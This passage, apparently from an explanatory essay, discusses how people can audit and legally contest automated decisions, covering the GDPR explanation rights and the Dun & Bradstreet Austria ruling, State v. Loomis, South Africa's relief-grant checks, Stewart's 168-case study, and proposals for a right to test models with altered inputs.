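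Data and documents help auditors choose better tests and trace a fault to somebody's decision. Casper and colleagues think companies could provide all this without leaking their models. Auditors could run analyses remotely on the company's servers or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements, much as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that some audits need more than queries but treats queries as the minimum for any audit. Queries work on any type of model and show how the system actually behaves, whereas documents describe what its makers intended or believed. For instance, Amsterdam's records from before the pilot would have described a model whose bias the city had largely removed.

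The investigations in this section mainly support Casper and colleagues' argument about data and documents. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know the label, and the journalists in Rotterdam needed the training records. None of the main findings depended on reading the numbers inside a network. This may be because the systems were fairly simple, or because outsiders rarely get that kind of access. Access to a model's internals could matter more as employers and agencies turn to language models. Karvonen and Marks, for example, could remove the racial gap in hiring decisions only from models whose internals were public.

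### Which systems get investigated

Like the searches for shortcuts in medical images, these investigations didn't cover a random sample of systems, so they can't show what share of all systems are faulty. Here owners can also refuse to cooperate, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. Amsterdam invited scrutiny of a project it had already abandoned, and an agency that never tested its model would have had no evaluations to share.

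Some findings apply beyond the system studied. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that an industry comparison of the ten most widely used health-risk tools was based on how well they predicted costs. Other tools that use costs as the label for the same purpose are likely to have a similar fault wherever unequal access to care makes costs a poor guide to need. The Rotterdam findings are harder to generalize because they depend on one city's inputs and past investigations.

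These investigations are also better at showing unequal or inaccurate results than at tracing them to a cause inside the model. Even the sepsis researchers, who had every score and every patient's records, could offer only likely causes for the original alarm's failures. If the alarm did not go off for a patient who then developed sepsis, her file would show that her score was low, but not which entry kept it low.

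## Legal rights and court challenges

A person may have a legal right to ask which entry in her file counted against her. In the European Union, this right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. Courts are still working out how much an organisation must tell her, and an answer that satisfies the law may not give her enough information to show that the decision was wrong.

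### What European law lets people demand

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must, under Article 22(3), at least let the person

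- have a human being intervene,
- express her point of view, and
- contest the decision.

A law that authorises automated decisions has to include safeguards of its own.

To help find out what she would be contesting, she can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 and, under Article 15(1)(h), for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision and about its expected consequences. Under other articles, she can have false data corrected, take the organisation to court and claim compensation.

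The right to contest covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank could argue that the right doesn't apply when a loan officer signs each refusal, even if the officer nearly always follows the software. Freiesleben and colleagues note that in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly for credit scores. That reading makes it harder for a credit agency to argue that it only supplies a number and leaves the decision to the lender.

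### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union mainly considered how much "meaningful information" an organisation must provide. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that it had already told CK enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

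The agency lost in court in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had equal weight, but the court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score.

Applicants learn little about a decision from being told that its factors were weighted equally. Suppose a credit score is the average of three factors, each worth between 0 and 100, and applicants need 50 to pass. A woman gets 60 for her age, 55 for the time she has lived at her address and 20 for her neighbourhood, so her score is (60 + 55 + 20)/3 = 45. The weights would be the same for someone who got 90 on each factor, so she needs to know her three values to see that she failed because of her neighbourhood.

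CK had won her case but still received nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligation. She sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency owed her. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
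- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value she received for each factor; and
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value (if, say, everyone aged 30 to 39 gets 60).

The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her. The information she had received, including the score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw this as a clear sign that the information was false. It reasoned that a right of access would be useless if companies could give incorrect answers that nobody could check.

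The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory. It found that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and cover the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the agency could say that a neighbourhood worth 35 points or more would have been enough.

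That sentence would be more useful to most people than the formula. The woman would learn from it that her neighbourhood had determined the outcome, and she could object that a neighbourhood may be a proxy for ethnicity. But an agency that had misdescribed its assessment could also misdescribe the reason for the outcome, and she couldn't tell. She could recalculate the score herself from the expert's list, but only if she were comfortable with formulas. Making an explanation easier to read can therefore make it harder to verify.

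The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. If an organisation believes that some of the information is a trade secret or includes other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. An official with both the formula and CK's file could also recalculate her score, though whether anyone does depends on the authority's staffing and expertise.

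### From an explanation to evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR already entitles people to more than explanations. They read the right to express a point of view as including the right to submit information that the model didn't use, such as the drafts of a student accused of cheating. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, and showing people their files is the most direct way to do that. They also argue that "explanation" covers anything that helps a person understand the decision, so it could include letting her try other inputs or telling her how many equally good models would have decided differently.

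The claim about a point of view is closest to the text of Article 22(3). A right to try other inputs goes further than the Court's press release, which suggests that the organisation tell the person about the effect of different data, leaving the organisation to choose which changes to report. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their demands could be expensive, since a bank would have to train several models that all met its standards and answer everyone who sent in new facts. Access to the model might also expose company secrets. They reply that the right to contest is empty without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

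In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that turns someone down to send an adverse-action notice naming specific factors, such as a high ratio of debt to income. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, regards this as one of the most developed explanation regimes in the world, but points out that the applicant can't check how the lender calculated the ratio. She can dispute a false debt, but she can't tell from the notice whether removing it would change the decision, or whether the lender approved similar applicants.

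### A secret score in a criminal sentence

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing the defendant, Loomis. COMPAS is the commercial reoffending score that Rudin compared with three short rules. Stewart cites the case as an example of a challenge that failed for lack of evidence. Loomis could not find out how the software weighted its inputs, verify his score or compare himself with similar defendants.

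The score may have been sound or may have rested on a false entry, and Loomis could not tell which. Marx and colleagues found that models of about the same accuracy can disagree about the same defendant, so even a correctly calculated score could have been close to arbitrary. To find out whether such models disagreed about him, Loomis would need access to the data and permission to train other models.

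Courts elsewhere have required more. Stewart cites a New Jersey ruling, *State v. Pickett*, that ordered disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a commercial program for analysing DNA evidence. According to Stewart, Canada's Supreme Court held in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) that risk tools used on Indigenous offenders must be validated for that population. A person can make an argument like Ewert's without seeing the tool's formula, because it concerns whether anyone tested the tool on people like them.

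### A relief grant and a bank deposit

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant failed people through a rule that was easy to understand. The grant began in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, and pays 370 rand (about $23) a month. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes in an article on allAfrica how new regulations in April 2022 restricted applications to the internet and in many cases treated the software's decision as final. The software checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and one test for income was whether an applicant had received any bank deposit.

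Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa give an example in the Daily Maverick. An unemployed person's aunt dies, and relatives pay money into his account for the funeral. He spends it on the funeral and then applies for the grant, but the software refuses him because he has received funds. A deposit may also be a loan, a transfer within the household, a contribution to a savings club, or money for someone who has no account.

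In this example the bank's record is accurate, but the system treats a deposit as a proxy for income, which works badly where many people live on shared and borrowed money. Gaffley reports that the system's databases were also outdated and full of errors, so they probably showed some unemployed people as having jobs. Correcting the databases would help those applicants but not the man with the funeral money.

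An explanation would not help him much either. Even a true and complete one, such as "We refused you because money came into your account", would tell him what to dispute without giving him a chance to say what the money was for. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa write that applicants get no opportunity to explain a deposit, and Gaffley notes that applications and appeals were both online-only. South Africa's data protection law also limits purely automated decisions and, according to the Daily Maverick article, guarantees human intervention and clear explanations. Human intervention would help him more than an explanation, provided the official could accept evidence about the funeral.

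The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, began the court case in July 2023, joined by the campaign group #PayTheGrants. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

The grant initially reached 16 million people, but by 2022 that had fallen to 5.6 million. The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process, but the figures don't show how many people who lost the grant still qualified for it. Both articles are also by critics of the system, and Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa work for the legal centre that represented a friend of the court (an outside body that advises the judges) in the appeal.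 They accept that a state with millions of applications has good reason to automate. The state could still use software to check every account if it asked applicants about a deposit before refusing them.

Challenging the rule took two organisations and a constitutional case, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence. A person who needs $23 a month probably cannot afford a lawyer, and winning an individual appeal would have left the rule in place for everyone else.

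### What 168 cases show

Stewart collected 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, housing, credit, benefits and criminal justice. He recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained about each system and whether they succeeded. Full access meant they had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases. Partial access meant they had outputs or could infer a pattern from overall figures. Success included a court judgment, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

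| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

In all, challengers with some access succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without access succeeded in one of 11. That one success came through political pressure, when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. All six failures with full access were suits against online platforms. Stewart attributes them to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Evidence could not help those plaintiffs because the law did not recognise their claims.

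Stewart stresses that these figures don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim looks strong. In an invented example with 100 strong claims and 100 weak ones, 90% of the strong claims and 10% of the weak ones succeed, whether or not the challengers see any evidence. If courts order disclosure in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, challengers with access win 81 + 1 = 82 of their 100 cases, and those without it win 9 + 9 = 18 of theirs. This gap comes entirely from which cases get disclosure, since access has no effect on the outcomes in this example.

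Stewart's method of classifying cases could widen the gap further. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could state a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised people over 50, and no access if they could only say that it was biased. People who can state a specific claim probably have a stronger case to begin with. Stewart also did all the classifying himself. When he reclassified 50 cases two weeks later, he reached the same verdict on access in 47 of them, which shows that he was consistent but not that someone else would agree with him.

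Some entries are also hard to reconcile with the sources. Stewart counts CK as having had full access, although she was in court because Dun & Bradstreet wouldn't give her the information. His text says challenges involving Macy's, Redfin and LinkedIn failed despite access, but his case list records no access for them. The list contains 14 resolved cases without access, one of them successful, while the table gives 11. The success rate is low on either count, but it is based on very few cases.

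The 93% success rate doesn't measure a refused applicant's chances either. The successes include the cost-based health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied and the original sepsis alarm, where researchers exposed the problem without any patient contesting a decision. Many others are actions by government agencies that can demand records and choose which cases to bring. For example, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law could show that iTutorGroup's hiring software filtered out older applicants, because the agency could examine many people's results, while a single applicant would have seen only her own rejection.

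Stewart also compared challengers by the quality of the explanation they had received. Among those with access to evidence, about 94% succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Among those without access, all four who had received a detailed explanation failed. He concludes that evidence matters far more than explanation. He may be right, but nearly everyone with access succeeded, which left little room for better explanations to improve the result, and four cases are too few to settle the question for people without access.

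His argument for a right to evidence doesn't depend on these rates. He argues that a challenge should fail if the evidence is against it, but not because the person could never get any evidence. Loomis's case supports this point whether or not his score was correct.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a right to test the system with altered inputs, which people could use without first filing a lawsuit. It would work as follows:

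1. Software contributes materially to a decision against someone. She has 30 days to request a test.
2. The organisation gives her access to a separate copy of the model version that made the decision. If it has not kept that version, the law presumes in her favour.
3. The copy first runs a standard set of changes chosen by a regulator, such as a different name or a reformatted date. This takes 10 to 15 queries. She can add her own changes up to a total of 50.
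4. For each change she sees the new score, its margin of uncertainty and her new rank among applicants, but nothing about the inside of the model.
5. She can appeal if a change reverses the decision or moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points. A shift of more than 5 points is enough if she was already close to the threshold, and so are three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination.
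6. The organisation has to justify the difference, and an independent adjudicator decides.

The right would still apply if a human reviewed the decision. If a company says its recruiter reached the same conclusion independently, Stewart would ask why it uses the score at all. If the score did influence the recruiter, the company has to justify how the score responds to the change.

His example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 when 0.60 is needed. She tries four changes:

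| Change to the application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| Older programming technologies to newer ones | 0.69 |

Stewart treats all four as signs that the system may respond to things unrelated to her qualifications. The name is the clearest sign, although changing it alone would not have got her through. The newer technologies are different skills, so an employer may have a good reason to prefer them. The graduation year is harder to interpret, because an application that claims 25 years of experience and a 2011 degree describes an unusual career. Arcuschin and colleagues' software rejected a test of age for a similar reason. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes should make no difference, and leaves that question to the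 adjudicator.

The limits on permitted shifts are also guesses. He says that rewording an application without changing its meaning typically moves its rank by 2 to 5 points, but he bases this on informal tests. He also estimates that about 8% of changes would move someone by more than 20 points. If that is right and the changes had independent effects, a standard set of 12 would produce at least one such shift for 1 − 0.92¹² = 63% of applicants. The effects on one person are unlikely to be independent, so the true share may be lower. But his proposed limit is 15 points, which more changes would exceed. Either many systems respond too strongly to trivial wording, or adjudicators would have to hear many appeals about noise.

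### Errors that counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote make a similar proposal, based on the weaknesses of counterfactual explanations. In these explanations, an organisation usually reports the smallest change that would have reversed its decision. Suppose an applicant called Kenji would have got a job if he'd had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The company could mention only the experience and still be telling the truth. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to demand a review on the grounds that being white would have got him the job, even if that isn't the smallest change, because race should have played no part in the decision. They therefore want the applicant, not the company, to choose which changes to consider.

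Changing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. If there are k yes/no characteristics that should not affect the decision, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes to test. Five characteristics give 31 combinations, which fit within Stewart's 50 queries, but six give 63.

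A counterfactual may also reveal a pattern that is sound for most people but wrong for the person concerned. In another of their examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case requires him to avoid too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction, provided he knows how diet, iron and his illness are related.

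This does not prove that the prediction was wrong, since he may be at high risk for another reason. Huang and Grote argue that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues applied a stricter standard when they found that counterfactuals can't justify overturning a decision. The two conclusions are compatible, because an odd counterfactual can justify reviewing a decision without justifying its reversal.

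A counterfactual can fail to reveal old data or a wrong formula, just as it could miss the false record of a missed payment. To catch such errors, Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants their records and asking whether they are correct, which they say guarantees that any input error is found. That guarantee seems too strong, because people overlook mistakes, and a wrong formula may not show up in the raw data. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. Suppose she pays $1,500 a month on debts and earns $5,000 a month before tax and $3,750 after tax. The bank's policy is to use income before tax, which gives a ratio of 30%, but its software uses income after tax and gets 40%. Every figure she supplied is correct, so to find the error she would also have to see the 40% ratio.

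Queries are least helpful when the model was trained to predict the wrong thing. A Black patient who tested the health-risk software by changing her race would have seen no difference, because the software did not use race. She could have learned that higher past costs raised her score, but not that costs understated the needs of patients like her. In South Africa, the man with the funeral money could remove the deposit and see the refusal change to an approval, but he would learn only that the deposit had caused the refusal, which he already knew.

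### Gaming, secrecy and the burden of testing

The usual objection to letting people query a model is that they will learn to cheat it. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system. But applicants can cheat without learning how the whole model works. If a higher income always helps, seven queries are enough to find the lowest passing income within a $100,000 range, to the nearest $1,000. The danger therefore depends on whether the bank verifies income. If it does, knowing the figure is harmless, and the Court of Justice already suggests giving people this kind of information. If it doesn't, applicants can lie whether or not they can query the model. Huang and Grote worry instead that privileged people are better placed to adapt their applications to what they learn, so a right to query models could increase inequality.

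Stewart's main precedent is fair housing testing in the United States. Since 1968, testers have submitted pairs of applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race, and he says the gaming that critics predicted never happened. The precedent is encouraging for detecting discrimination, but trained staff from civil rights organisations, who aren't seeking a flat themselves, do most of the testing. For fraud detection, where a successful cheat could do more damage, Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run the tests.

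Companies could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system. Stewart compares this with car makers' fraud in emissions tests. He proposes unannounced checks by regulators, compulsory logs showing whether the two versions process cases differently, and penalties if they do.

Testing protects trade secrets better than handing over a formula, but the protection weakens with each query. Huang and Grote note that someone with enough answers can reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from it. Methods that protect privacy work only if the number of queries is limited, but a challenger who can make more queries is more likely to find useful evidence, so Huang and Grote would set the limit according to what is at stake. Comparing applicants raises a separate privacy problem, because the list of scores that CK's expert wanted concerned other people. The Court's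 solution of giving such data to an authority protects those people, but the challenger then has to rely on someone else's check.

The person who has to decide what to test carries the heaviest burden. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life but not which parts of it matter to the doctor. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after a personality test, knew that he had bipolar disorder but might not have connected it with the test. Huang and Grote suggest providing caseworkers who know the model and earlier disputes, and a summary of the features that usually matter most. Stewart would add publicly funded testing services, reports in plain language and help at libraries. He also wants the tests to work offline, which would matter in a country where some grant applicants can't afford the data to apply online.

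Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, or one for every 25 people who use credit, and that each costs $5 to $10 to handle. That comes to $40 million to $80 million a year. A dispute about a model's behaviour would probably cost more, because an adjudicator has to judge whether a difference was justified, while many credit disputes only require someone to check a record.

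Stewart's safeguards against gaming could also obstruct the people best able to use the right. One limits each person to ten queries a month across all applications, so a standard set of 12 changes would take more than a month. Another flags coordinated testing, such as 100 applicants submitting the same sequence of changes. Stewart also wants applicants to pool their results to reveal patterns of discrimination, but a civil rights group that organised this would be flagged too.
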